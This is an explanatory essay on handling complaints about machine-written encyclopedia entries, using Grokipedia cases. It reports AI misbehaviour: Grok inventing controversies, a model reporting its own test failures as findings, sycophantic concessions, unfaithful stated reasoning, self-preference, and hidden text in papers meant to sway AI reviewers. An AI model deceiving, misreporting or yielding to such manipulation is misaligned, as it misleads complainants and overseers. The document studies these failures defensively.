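The most serious argument against grading is that it favours people who want entries to flatter them. If a minister could appeal when the operator kept a scandal in an entry, but readers could not appeal when the operator removed it, mistakes in the minister's favour would last longer. After enough disputes, entries on powerful people would become kinder than the evidence warrants. The table therefore lets anyone appeal against the removal of sourced text. Readers can only do so if they can see that text has been removed, so the operator has to log removals, at least in outline.

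Grading complainants also takes effort that could go into checking facts, because the operator has to decide who counts as a close relative, whether a charity really represents a group and whether the person writing is the subject. The operator could grade complaints by their seriousness instead. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, considers how much harm a problem has caused, whether it affects vulnerable people and how many people it affects, according to its *Data protection framework*. A stranger who reports that an entry falsely calls someone a murderer would then get as quick a response as the person accused.

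Reviewers should choose which complaint to read first by how serious it is rather than by who sent it. Seriousness doesn't settle who can appeal if the reviewer gets it wrong, though, and a person whom an entry calls a murderer has a much stronger claim to an appeal than a stranger does. A large operator can sort its queue by harm and grant appeals according to the complainant's connection to the entry. A small operator with a few complaints a week could give every complainant full reasons and an appeal, which would probably take less work than finding out who they all are.

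## What a complainant should have to prove

In January 2026 Charlie Savage, a New York Times reporter who writes about national security law, looked up his Grokipedia entry. It had the basic facts of his life right, but a section on controversies described articles that did not exist. According to the entry, Savage had written about Kevin Clinesmith, a former FBI lawyer, on 30 July 2020, and a writer at National Review, a conservative magazine, had then accused him of quoting selectively from Clinesmith's plea agreement. Savage (2026) explains in *Grokipedia’s Politicized Hallucinations (About Me)* that Grok had reversed a real episode, in which he had pointed out errors in the magazine's coverage and its writer had conceded the main one.

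A reader using the name Virginia Belmont, who described herself as an experienced Wikipedia editor, offered to try to get the entry corrected. She asked Grok to read Savage's post about the errors, confirm that he was right and make the changes. Grok rejected the request as "too vague and broad", and also because Savage had published the post himself and might want to counter criticism.

Savage thought this was a reasonable general policy but could not see how to satisfy it, because no independent source reports that an invented event never happened (*Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News*, 2026).

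He then realised that Clinesmith had not pleaded guilty until 19 August, so nobody could have quoted the plea agreement in July. Belmont tried again, asking only about the accusation of selective quotation and adding a link to the Justice Department's dated press release. This time Grok deleted the accusation. It also accepted Savage's post, which it now called reliable because it came from the subject. Savage later got Grok to fix or delete most of the other false claims.

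Grok's reversal on the post is partly defensible, because a denial becomes more credible when an independent document supports it. But the press release helped only because Grok had invented a date. If the entry had contained only the undated claim that critics accused Savage of selective quotation, the release could not have contradicted it. An operator that requires evidence against a claim before removing it will tend to remove detailed fabrications and keep vague ones.

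### When finding nothing is evidence

When Grok rejected Belmont's first request, it noted that no searches had confirmed any errors. It should have searched for the articles that the entry described. When Savage searched Google for another invented controversy, in which the Washington Examiner supposedly demanded that he retract his coverage, he found nothing.

An empty search is stronger evidence that Grok invented an article when the search was more likely to find a real one. If a search finds 95% of real articles, it comes up empty 5% of the time when the article exists and 100% of the time when Grok invented it. Dividing 100% by 5% gives a likelihood ratio of 20. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* calls this ratio a standard measure of how far evidence favours one hypothesis over another. The reviewer multiplies the starting odds of fabrication by the ratio.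 If a fabrication and a real article seemed equally likely beforehand, the odds become 20 to 1, or a probability of about 95% that Grok made the article up.

The result is much weaker if the search is poor or the reviewer already had good reason to trust the claim.

| Chance that the search would find a real article | Probability of fabrication after an empty search, starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
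|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 69% |
| 50% | 67% | 18% |
| 10% | 53% | 11% |

An article in a national magazine with a full online archive belongs in the top row, while a 1974 report in a village newspaper belongs in the bottom row. A paper in an expensive trade journal may belong in the bottom row too. Wikipedia's verifiability policy forbids editors to reject reliable sources just because they are difficult or expensive to access.

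A second empty search adds little if it uses the same index as the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two cameras pointing at the same spot. If one records a man who looks like the suspect, the other probably will too, so the second picture adds little evidence. A reviewer would learn more from the magazine's own archive than from another search engine.

An empty search also shows only that a source is missing. The claim may still be true, since most events in ordinary people's lives never reach a newspaper. Some false claims do have sources, as DiResta discovered when Grok repeated false testimony to Congress about her team. When a claim has no published source, an operator that keeps a record of the pages the model read can run a better test than a web search by checking whether any of those pages contained the claim. If none did, the operator had no basis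 for publishing it.

### How sure to be before removing a claim

A reviewer who has estimated the probability that a claim is false still has to decide what to do about it. Call this probability p. Let H be the harm from leaving a false claim in the entry, and V the loss to readers from removing a true one. Keeping the claim has an expected cost of p × H, and removing it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × V. Removal is the better choice when the first cost is larger, which happens when

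p > V / (V + H).

The entry that reports the retired bus driver's bankruptcy could lose him a tenancy if it is false, and few readers need to know it even if it is true. With H at 9 and V at 1, the operator should remove the claim if there is more than a 10% chance that it is false. By contrast, a false warning that a medicine reacts dangerously with alcohol does little damage, but removing a true one could put someone in hospital. With H at 2 and V at 8, the reviewer should be more than 80% sure that the warning is false before removing it.

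If the probability that Savage's supposed dispute with the Examiner was fabricated were 50%, the operator would remove the story under the 10% threshold but keep it under the 80% threshold. After a search found nothing and raised that probability to 95%, the operator would remove the story under either threshold.

Legal theorists have applied the same reasoning to trials. If convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 90%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, as they may be in a civil case, the threshold is 50%.

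Günther (2026), in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, argues that the threshold for a conviction must never fall below one half, because a judge would then convict people who were probably innocent. The same objection is weaker against removing a claim that is 85% likely to be true, because Günther's argument depends on a wrongful conviction punishing someone when a wrongful acquittal does not. In an encyclopedia, the person who suffers is usually the subject of a false claim that stays up. Removing a sentence also does not declare it false, and the operator should record lack of support as the reason for the removal.

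The share of removals that are mistakes depends on the complaints as well as the threshold. With a 10% threshold, an operator that receives 100 complaints about claims that each have a 15% chance of being false will remove all of them, and about 85 will have been true. If most complaints concern blatant fabrications, nearly every removal will be right. A 50% threshold produces the fewest mistakes overall, so an operator that sets a lower one for accusations accepts more mistakes to avoid the worst ones.

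No reviewer can tell a probability of 9% from one of 12%, so the formula cannot settle borderline cases. Some legal scholars reject numerical thresholds altogether. Pardo and Allen, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, would accept whichever version of events best explains the evidence. Savage would do well under that test too, because his account explains how Grok could have built the false story out of a real one. But the best explanation for a weakly sourced claim of bankruptcy may be that the bankruptcy happened, and the operator would still have good reason to remove the claim. The formula at least prevents an operator from demanding as much proof from the bus driver as from someone who disputes a drug warning.

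### Who sets the values

Neither the subject of an entry nor the operator should set H or V during a dispute. The subject has a reason to exaggerate H, and the operator has a reason to ignore V because removing a claim is cheaper than defending it in court.

Günther takes the values for criminal trials from the penalties in the law. In his example, three years in prison count as one unit of severity. A wrongful murder conviction with a 30-year sentence is then ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, which gives a threshold for conviction of about 91%. The choice of three years is arbitrary, but lawmakers set the sentences before the trial.

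An operator could likewise publish a schedule of H and V for types of claim before any complaint arrives, and ask readers and outside experts to comment on it. H would be high for crimes, illnesses and debts, especially those of private people. V would be high for safety warnings and for what officials do in office. For a minister accused of taking bribes, both would be high and the threshold would be near one half, so the operator would have to decide on the evidence. The operator should leave its own legal costs out of the schedule. It can also mostly ignore readership, because a popular entry spreads true and false claims alike, which raises H and V together.

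### What Wikipedia and the courts require

Wikipedia requires whoever adds or restores a claim, whether or not it concerns a living person, to cite a reliable source that directly supports it. The burden then shifts to anyone who wants to remove the claim, who must identify a specific problem, for example that the source is unreliable or does not support the text. Under the same rule, the operator of a machine-written work would have to support a disputed claim first, because the operator's model added it.

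The CJEU (2022) placed more of the burden on the complainant in *TU and RE v Google*. Two managers of a group of investment companies wanted Google to remove links to critical articles from searches for their names. They said the articles contained false claims. Google refused, partly because it did not know whether the articles were accurate, according to the CJEU's press release *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)* (2022).

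The court held that the complainant must show that the information, or more than a minor part of it, is manifestly inaccurate. Google can demand only evidence that the person can reasonably be expected to look for, and it cannot require a court judgment against the publisher. If that evidence makes the error obvious, Google must remove the link. Otherwise it can refuse, and the person can go to a regulator or a court. Google does not have to investigate the facts itself, because the court feared that search engines would then remove true articles almost automatically to avoid the work. Panopticon's *Erasure requests* (2022), a commentary by barristers, describes the ruling as an attempt not to burden either side unreasonably.

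The operator of a machine-written encyclopedia could not easily rely on this ruling, because the court treated linking to other people's pages as different from publishing. An operator can hardly plead ignorance about text its own model wrote. The court's adviser, Advocate General Pitruzzella, had earlier proposed that search engines make whatever checks were within their specific capacities (CJEU, *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-460/20*, 2022). That approach would suit an encyclopedia better, because its operator can at least open the pages the encyclopedia cites.

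In *Deldits* (2025), the CJEU considered what evidence an authority may demand from someone who wants a correction. An Iranian refugee had obtained asylum in Hungary with medical certificates stating that they had a male gender identity, but the asylum register listed the refugee as female. They used the same certificates to request a correction, and the authority refused because they had not proved that they had undergone surgery. The court ruled that an authority may ask for relevant and sufficient evidence, but never for proof of surgery, and that a medical certificate may be enough (the CJEU's *GDPR and transgender identity* (2025)). It also objected that officials had introduced the requirement without legislation, according to *CJEU Case C-247/23 / Judgment* (2025), a summary by the EU's fundamental rights agency.

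An operator should therefore publish its evidence rules in advance and ask for the least intrusive proof that will do. The bus driver should not have to send his bank statements if the operator can check a public register of bankruptcies.

Hungary's supreme court has since read *Deldits* narrowly. According to EU Law Analysis (2026), it held that the country's personal data register records sex at birth, not lived gender identity, so there was no inaccuracy to correct. An organisation can avoid the question of evidence this way, by narrowing what its records are supposed to show. An encyclopedia's operator might argue that its entries only report what sources contain, but that would not defend a claim that appears in no source.

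### Facts that only the subject knows

In 2012 Philip Roth disputed Wikipedia's article on his novel *The Human Stain*, which is about a black professor who passes as white. The article reported that critics saw a resemblance between the professor and Anatole Broyard, a literary critic who had also passed as white. In August someone who claimed to be Roth's biographer deleted the passage. An editor restored it within a minute and asked, "Can you verify that?" An administrator then accepted that an author is the greatest authority on their own work, but still insisted on secondary sources.

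Roth replied with an open letter in The New Yorker. WRVO (2012) quotes his objection to the phrase "allegedly inspired by the life of the writer Anatole Broyard". He explained that the book came from an unhappy episode in the life of his friend, the Princeton sociologist Melvin Tumin. Wikipedia's editors had added his comments by that afternoon, according to the Associated Press (2012).

*Author criticizes Wikipedia article; Wales attacks UK government proposal* (The ed17, 2012) gives Wikipedia's side. Before the letter, the Wikipedia article had attributed the comparison to critics and included Roth's statement that he learned of Broyard's ancestry only after starting the novel. Roth had apparently never publicly named Tumin as his inspiration.

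The two claims needed different evidence. Published reviews prove that critics saw a resemblance, and nothing Roth wrote could change that. But only Roth knew what had inspired him. His letter assured readers that the words were his, but otherwise proved little more about his inspiration than a private message would have.

Another novelist, Emily St. John Mandel, had similar trouble getting her Wikipedia article to record her divorce. She had discussed her marriage in an interview about ten years earlier, and a Wikipedia editor wanted a comparable source for the divorce, according to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Wikipedia and the existential status of divorce* (2022). Kirkus Reviews' *Emily St. John Mandel gives an unusual interview* (2022) describes how an editor at Slate helped her solve the problem, but few people can get a magazine to publish their marital status.

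Wikipedia's verifiability policy is more flexible than these two cases suggest. Editors may use what people publish about themselves, even on social media, if it is clearly authentic, not unduly self-serving and not about anyone else. An operator could go further by accepting a signed statement from a verified subject and publishing it as the citation. A statement from Mandel about the divorce would easily meet Wikipedia's conditions. Savage's denial would not, because it defends his reputation and concerns another journalist. He would still need other evidence, such as a search that finds nothing.

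### When a citation does not support its claim

Savage would not have had to prove a negative if Grokipedia's operator had been required to defend its citations. One footnote pointed to the National Review writer's admission that Savage was right. A paragraph about biased reporting on John Durham, the prosecutor who reviewed the FBI's Russia investigation, cited Durham's report, which does not mention Savage, and a CNN column that referred favourably to Savage's work. Another paragraph accused Savage of bias and cited a law professor who had written that he did not think Savage was biased against the military. A fourth passage cited no source.

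The operator is well placed to carry the burden in such cases. It chose the citations and can reopen them in seconds with its model, while the complainant has already done about as much as an outsider can. Having to find a better source or drop the claim would also give the operator a reason to check citations before publishing them. The Munich court took a similar approach when it required Google to compare disputed summaries with their sources.

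A citation can fail even though the claim is true. The publisher may have moved the page, or the model may have attached the source to the wrong sentence. A politician with a bribery conviction could search his entry for broken links and demand that the operator delete each paragraph that had one. With an AI tool, he could challenge 200 citations in an afternoon. Sources also support claims to different degrees, so people might disagree about whether a report that a firm lost several contracts supports the claim that it was struggling.

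These are good reasons to give the operator time to find another source, but not to make the complainant prove that the claim is false. A copy of the court's judgment would replace the politician's broken link. If so many citations fail that the operator cannot keep up, it has published entries that it cannot support. Before deleting a claim, the operator should have to search for another source and record where it looked, so that it does not delete true claims too readily.

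Once the operator has found a reliable source that supports the claim, the complainant should have to show why that source is wrong. DiResta, for example, would have had to rebut the testimony to Congress, perhaps by tracing its figure of 22 million censored tweets to the original source.

### What readers see during a dispute

While the operator considers a complaint, it can leave the text alone, mark it as disputed or hide it. Wikipedia's editors can add "citation needed" to an unsourced claim or "failed verification" to one that its source does not support. But they must immediately remove poorly sourced, contentious claims about living people. Wikipedia's policy quotes a 2006 email in which Jimmy Wales complained that editors were tagging speculation when they should remove it "aggressively". In *TU and RE*, the CJEU required a search engine to add a warning once it knows of legal or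 regulatory proceedings over a page's accuracy. Article 18 of the GDPR can require an operator to hide the disputed text.

A "disputed" mark works well for a date, because readers can allow for the doubt and still use the rest of the entry, but it works badly for an accusation. Someone who reads that a doctor has a "disputed" fraud conviction still learns of the accusation and may assume it is partly true. The operator should hide the accusation if its citation has failed or the complainant has produced evidence against it.

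The formula for removal can also guide this choice, but H and V now cover only the days until the decision. Readers lose almost nothing if a true sentence about a museum's funding is hidden for a week, but a true sentence about a minister's conviction could lose most of its value to them if it is hidden in the week before an election. A false report of bankruptcy does the most damage while its subject is looking for a flat. The complaint form should therefore include a question about whether anything urgent depends on the decision, and reviewers should take urgent cases first.

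Hidden text should return only with a source that supports it. After that, only a complaint with new evidence should hide it again. Otherwise, the politician could keep his conviction out of sight by complaining every week.

The operator also needs a rule for disputes it fails to decide on time, since a mark added at the start of Grokipedia's freeze might have stayed up for five months. An accusation whose citation has failed should stay hidden until someone finds a source. If a claim is well sourced, the mark should expire and the text should stay visible, so that a complainant gains nothing from delay.

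## Whether a language model can judge disputes fairly

On Grokipedia, Grok alone applies the rules of evidence. A trustworthy judge, human or machine, gets most disputes right and rules the same way on the same facts. Such a judge is also independent of the author, resists pressure, gives the actual reasons for its rulings, and admits when the evidence does not settle a dispute.

Most of the evidence on whether language models can judge disputes fairly comes from exam questions, summaries and office work, not from complaints about encyclopedia entries. Several of the best experiments also used models that their makers have since replaced.

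### Checking claims and finding contradictions

*Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani et al., 2025) describes CLAIRE, a system that takes a fact from one article, searches the rest of Wikipedia for related passages and shows a person any that seem to conflict with it. In the same amount of time, experienced Wikipedia editors found 64.7% more inconsistencies with CLAIRE than without it. Semnani and colleagues estimated from a random sample that at least 3.3% of facts in the English Wikipedia contradict another fact there.

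The results were weaker without a person. When the researchers gave fully automated systems one contradictory fact and one consistent fact, the best system rated the contradictory one as more suspect about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Newer models probably do better, but after finding a contradiction, the reviewer still has to work out which passage is wrong.

Models can also check whether a cited page supports a sentence. Wu and colleagues (2025) used an automated system, SourceCheckup, to do this on a large scale for seven models' answers to medical questions. Between 50% and 90% of the answers were not fully supported by the sources they cited, and doctors' independent assessments backed up the results. A model that writes unsupported sentences may therefore still be able to catch them, since comparing one sentence with one page is a much narrower task than writing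 an article.

Models still have trouble with tasks that require judgment. The research group Epoch AI gave six leading models tasks from its own work and graded them by the standards it applies to employees. The two best met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). They did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended tasks. In a later round, which Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none of six models, including the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard for employees. In one of the earlier experiments, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of its test runs could not return an answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

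In a dispute over an alleged fabrication, a reviewer that made the same kind of mistake might conclude that no source exists when its search tool had simply failed, and delete a true claim. An operator can guard against this by having the reviewer first search for an article known to exist in the same archive.

### The same request in different words

Robert Hart of The Verge found inconsistent decisions in the edit log for Grokipedia's entry on Musk. A user asked Grok to verify a quotation linking the fall of Rome to low birth rates, and Grok rejected the request as unnecessary. It then accepted a similar request with different wording and added the kind of information it had called unnecessary. Hart concluded that people could easily learn to phrase requests so that Grok accepts them.

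A single pair of requests cannot show how often this happens or whether the wording caused it. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so Grok might have decided differently on an identical request. Either cause would be bad for the person whose request Grok rejected.

Inconsistent rulings also let people succeed by resubmitting rejected requests. If a reviewer has a 20% chance of accepting a certain bad request each time it arrives, someone who submits it five times has about a 67% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.8⁵). The operator can prevent such repeat attempts by attaching the earlier ruling to any resubmission and reopening the case only for new evidence or a specific error in the ruling.

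Experience also helps complainants. Virginia Belmont, who got the false claims about Charlie Savage corrected, had already submitted more than 100 suggestions to Grokipedia. She described the process to Savage as trying to persuade the AI to change its mind. A first-time complainant lacks this practice, so a model that responds to phrasing has some of the same bias towards insiders as Wikipedia's noticeboards.

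The operator can measure inconsistency cheaply by submitting the same dispute several times, varying the wording and the order of the two sides. Zheng and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*. When they asked GPT-4 which of two answers was better and then swapped their order, it gave the same verdict both times in only 65% of cases. GPT-4 is old, but the test works for any model. If the rulings on a dispute differ, the operator can send it to a person.

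### Confident complainants who are wrong

Language models tend to agree with the person they are talking to, a habit researchers call sycophancy. In *SycEval* (2025), Fanous and colleagues asked three models questions about mathematics and medicine and then challenged their answers, arguing for a wrong answer when the model had been right and for the right answer when it had been wrong. The models gave way in 58% of cases, moving to a correct answer in about 44% of all cases and to an incorrect one in about 15%.

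A correction channel should change a wrong answer after a valid objection, so only the 15% counts against the models here. But challenges that included a citation were the most effective at getting them to switch to a wrong answer. Correction forms ask complainants for citations, and a reviewer that credits a citation without opening it will often make this mistake.

Grok does resist some pressure. Hart found that it had rejected repeated requests from users to greatly understate the death toll of the Holocaust. But the Holocaust is among the best-documented events in history, and the correct figures appear many times in a model's training data. That data contains much less about a retired bus driver, so a model has less basis for rejecting a confident falsehood about one.

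Some complainants go further and write their submissions to sway a model reviewer. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei reported finding 17 research papers that contained text meant to get a favourable verdict from an AI reviewer. An encyclopedia's model reviewer is vulnerable in the same way, because it has to read the complaint and the pages cited in it, all of which the complainant may have written. Developers have made models harder to manipulate, but no defence works every time. A model that reads untrusted text should therefore not be able to make the most harmful changes without someone else's approval.

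### A preference for its own writing

A reviewer should not favour a sentence because of who wrote it, but language models often prefer their own writing.

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) investigated whether language models favour their own writing because they recognise it. Each model compared its own summaries of news articles with summaries by other models and by people. GPT-4 could often tell which summary was its own. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own work better, the models' preference for it also grew.

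A model might also prefer its own text because that text is better. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used tasks with verifiable answers, such as mathematics problems, to separate the two explanations. Stronger models favoured their own answers mostly when those answers were correct. When a strong model was wrong, however, it was more likely than a weak one to favour its own answer. Having the models reason at length before judging reduced this tendency.

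A low average bias should not reassure complainants much, because complaints are concentrated on the cases where the model was wrong. Grok rejects about a third of its own suggestions, but this does not settle whether it can judge disputes fairly, because in those cases it compares a new proposal with the existing entry and may have written both.

The operator can hide who wrote each version by restating the entry's and the complainant's in the same plain style, labeling them A and B, and asking the reviewer which one the sources support. This would remove stylistic cues to authorship, but it would not help if whatever led the model to write the false version also leads the model to judge it correct.

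### Stated reasons and admitted ignorance

Grok gives a reason for every decision, which many human moderators do not, but that reason may not be the real one. Researchers at Anthropic tested other models for this problem in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints about the answers to questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

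People also give reasons that they thought of afterwards, and a complainant can still check whether the stated reason justifies the ruling. But answering that reason may not change the ruling if something else decided the case. An operator can test for this by changing the case so that the stated reason no longer applies, then asking again. If Grok's stated reason for rejecting a blog post is that the entry's subject wrote it, Grok should accept the same post from an independent historian.

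The burden of proof applies only when the evidence leaves a dispute open, so a reviewer that always picks a winner instead of admitting ignorance never uses it. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess at factual questions when they do not know the answer. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports November rates of 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

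Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, guessed wrongly on about 5%, and declined to answer the other 37%. If it had guessed as often as GPT-6.2 Astra, it would have answered about 25% wrongly. GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the most knowledgeable models on the same test, so an operator that chose its reviewer by knowledge alone could easily end up with one that guesses more than half the time when it doesn't know the answer.

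A reviewer that has the relevant documents has less need to guess, so these rates overstate the risk in an ordinary dispute over a citation. They matter more for obscure subjects, where relevant documents are scarce.

### What machine judges do better

Some of Wikipedia's requests for comment go stale because nobody wants to read the thread. A language model can read an argument of 300 comments as easily as one of three, and it can decide within minutes, as Grok did before the freeze. It can also examine a complaint about a minor river in Benin as thoroughly as one about a president, while volunteers choose the topics that interest them.

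A model also has no personal history with the complainant, so it holds no grudge from past arguments, and it does not try to impress other editors. Training can still bias it, for example by giving it a political slant, but it has no reason to single out one person unless someone has instructed it to.

Models can also produce careful criticism. A Harvard working paper compared AI-written reviews of unpublished research papers with reviews by well-paid human experts. Former journal editors who did not know which reviews were AI-written preferred the AI's in the large majority of cases, according to Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*. An AI judge also preferred them, but this is weaker evidence because a model may favour writing like its own. Writing a useful review is easier than ruling on a dispute, because the paper's author can ignore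 a bad comment.

A language model should therefore be compared with the human reviewers an operator would actually employ. Without the model, many complaints would get no review, and the bus driver may prefer a review by a model that is right nine times in ten to none.

### Judging one's own case

The principle that nobody should judge their own case is old. In 1610 the English judge Edward Coke considered the case of Thomas Bonham, a doctor whom London's College of Physicians had fined and jailed for practising without its licence. Coke objected that the college was both judge and party, since it kept half of the fines.

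xAI trains Grok and has a reputation and legal costs to protect, so the principle arguably applies even though Grok itself collects no fines and feels no embarrassment about its mistakes. According to a New York Times analysis cited by CJR, Musk had earlier manipulated Grok's responses case by case. Ryan McGrady, a researcher at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, told CJR that Musk seemed to be creating a "centrally controlled knowledge production system". Grok's owner has a stake in the result when someone disputes the entry on Musk or on a rival company.

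The other reason for the principle applies even if the owner never interferes. An author who misread a source once may well misread it again. A model that reviews its own text with the same weights and search results is likely to repeat its error.

A good argument for letting authors handle complaints first is that they know which sources they used and can correct an obvious mistake at once. A human author's admission of error is credible because it is embarrassing. A model's admission is weaker evidence that the entry was wrong, because a model has nothing to lose by admitting an error and models concede too readily. A quick correction is still welcome if an independent document supports it. Complainants most need a different judge when the author refuses a correction, because that is when the problem of authors judging their own work is worst.

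Having a second copy of the same model review a dispute adds almost nothing. A different model helps more, but the benefit is limited because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Models from different companies learn from largely the same web pages, which now include Grokipedia's.

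Appeals can be much less effective when two models make the same mistakes. Suppose the first model wrongly rejects 20 of every 100 valid complaints, and all 20 people appeal to a second model that wrongly rejects valid complaints at the same rate. If the two models' mistakes were unrelated, only 4 people would lose again. If the second model repeated the first one's mistake half the time, 10 would.

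xAI could not retrain another company's model to protect Musk, but it would still write the model's instructions and could replace it if its rulings were inconvenient. To limit this control, an operator would have to publish the instructions and commit to a reviewer for a fixed period. It would also need another judge for disputes about the company that supplies the reviewer.

A human panel doesn't share the model's weights, so using one avoids the problem of shared errors. Its members can also telephone a court clerk or notice that a source was meant as a joke. But if they see the model's ruling first, they may simply approve it, so they should look at the evidence and record a provisional view before reading the ruling. If the operator pays the panel and can dismiss its members, they are not independent of the operator, however many of them there are. To remove that conflict of interest,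 someone outside the operator must appoint the members, or they must have secure terms.

### Community Notes

X already lets language models write notes for its Community Notes programme, but people decide which notes appear. Users add short notes to posts they consider misleading, and other users rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. A note appears to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

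Wojcik and colleagues (2022) describe the formula in *Birdwatch*, named after the programme's original title. The ratings count as 1, 0.5 and 0, and the system predicts the rating that user *u* will give note *n* as

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

Here μ is the general level of ratings, i_u is how generous the user is, and i_n is the note's general helpfulness. The last term represents viewpoint. If the user's number f_u and the note's number f_n have the same sign, the user will probably like the note, and if the signs differ, the user will probably dislike it. The system is given no information about anyone's politics. It finds the numbers that best fit all the ratings, with a penalty for large values that is five times as heavy on the i terms as on the f terms, so it attributes as much of a note's popularity as it can to viewpoint and only the rest to helpfulness. In the original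 design, a note needed an i_n of at least 0.40 to appear.

Suppose μ is 0.2, everyone is equally generous, and users have a viewpoint of +1 or −1. All the +1 users rate a partisan note 1, and all the −1 users rate it 0. If 80% of the raters are +1 users, the note has an average of 0.8. But an i_n of 0.3 and an f_n of 0.5 explain these ratings exactly, since 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 is 1 and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 is 0. The note fails. A second note averages 0.7 on both sides, which gives it an i_n of 0.5 and an f_n of 0. It appears, although its average is lower. (The example ignores the penalties.)

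Agreement between opponents is better evidence that a note is helpful than agreement between allies, because shared politics can't explain it. Someone may call a note helpful just because it embarrasses the other side, but people on that side have no such motive. Both sides can still be wrong, and a true statement that one side hates may never get both sides' approval.

In July 2025 X began letting outside developers' AI systems write notes, while leaving the rating to people. In *Supernotes* (2024), De, Bakker and colleagues had already used a model to combine the existing notes on a post into new ones, and a second program to predict which version a varied group of raters would find most helpful. Participants preferred the result to the best existing note 75.2% of the time. This shows that a model can write text that people find fair, but not that the text is accurate, because the participants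 judged helpfulness.

The programme's main weakness is that most notes never get enough agreement to be published. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas found in 2025 that more than 90% of submitted notes had never been shown to the public. A similar rate in an encyclopedia would leave most disputed entries unchanged.

The method fits disputes over slant, which neither documents nor a single judge can settle well. A model could draft three ways to introduce Governor DeWine's record on abortion, and readers with different politics could rate them. The method would be useless for the bus driver, whose entry might attract only two raters and whose finances should not be put to a public vote. Replacing the raters with models would defeat the purpose, because agreement between judges is informative only if they tend to make different mistakes.

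### When a model could rule alone

Epoch AI stopped testing models on making basic charts because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates chart-making in its own work. An operator could hand disputes over to a model in the same way, one kind of error at a time, once the model judges that kind as well as a competent person does.

To test whether a model can judge disputes fairly, the operator would collect real disputes of one kind and have independent experts establish the right answers. The set should include dishonest complaints about true claims, since a model that accepts every complaint would score perfectly on honest ones. The operator would count wrongful refusals and wrongful removals separately, because they harm different people. The operator should also give the model each dispute several times, with different wording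 each time.

The test has to be large. If a model makes no mistakes in *n* randomly chosen disputes, its true error rate is below roughly 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. A perfect record in 300 disputes shows only that the model errs less than 1% of the time, and showing a rate below 0.1% would take 3,000 disputes without a mistake. The test also has to be repeated whenever the operator changes the model or complainants change their tactics.

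The first disputes that language models could judge fairly are probably those that one authoritative document can settle, such as a museum's opening date or the name of a prime minister. Broken citations and contradictions within an entry are also good candidates, as long as the model is allowed to answer that it cannot tell which side is right. A mistake in these disputes usually does little harm, and a reader with a better source can reverse it.

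Biographies that mix up two people are harder to judge, and a model should send them to a person unless a fact as clear as a date of death separates the two lives. When a complaint concerns an accusation against a living subject, a model could hide the sentence at once if the citation does not support it, but a person should make any decision to reject the complaint or permanently remove a well-sourced claim.

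Slant may never suit a single model, because experts could not agree on the right answers for the test.

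## Making a correction last

Grok corrected the false claim of a divorce in Nuseir Yassin's entry by changing the stored text. That fixes the page for the next reader, but the model may bring the error back when it regenerates the entry. The error may also remain elsewhere.

Suppose a machine-written entry on an architect named Maria Keller states that she divorced in 2019, although she has never married. The model relied on a website that compiles public records, which had attributed another Maria Keller's divorce to her. She complains, and a reviewer agrees with her.

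### Where the divorce can survive

The reviewer first deletes the sentence and looks for other references to the claim in the entry, such as a mention of Keller's "former husband". Other entries may repeat the claim. For example, the entry on her firm might state that she founded it after the divorce. Adair has two Grokipedia entries, so if only one were corrected, the other would still list him as manager of the Chicago White Sox. The reviewer should therefore search the whole work for Keller's name and have a model read the passages around each mention.

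The records website still lists the divorce, and the model may read it again. If the operator regenerates the entry every month and each rewrite has a 10% chance of restoring the claim, there is about a 72% chance that it will reappear within a year (1 − 0.9¹²).

If the website is generally poor, the operator could exclude it from the model's sources. But excluding a good newspaper because of one mistake would deprive the encyclopedia of thousands of accurate facts. For a mostly reliable source, it is better to attach a note that the model receives with the page, explaining that the 2019 divorce belongs to a different Maria Keller. The operator should also exclude sites that copied the old entry, or the model will use those copies as evidence for the same mistake.

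If the claim is in the model's weights, it can return even when no source contains it. The operator can then block the output or change the model.

### Blocking the output

An output block is a filter outside the model that checks its text and stops certain words or statements. It is quick to install and does not change the weights. The simplest version blocks a name. OpenAI offered this to Max Schrems when it said it could not correct his birth date.

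A name filter also cuts off answers about everyone else with that name. In December 2024 Ars Technica reported that ChatGPT broke off its answers whenever it was about to write certain names. One was that of Brian Hood, an Australian politician, because ChatGPT had falsely said that he went to prison for bribery. Another was David Mayer, which OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged by mistake.

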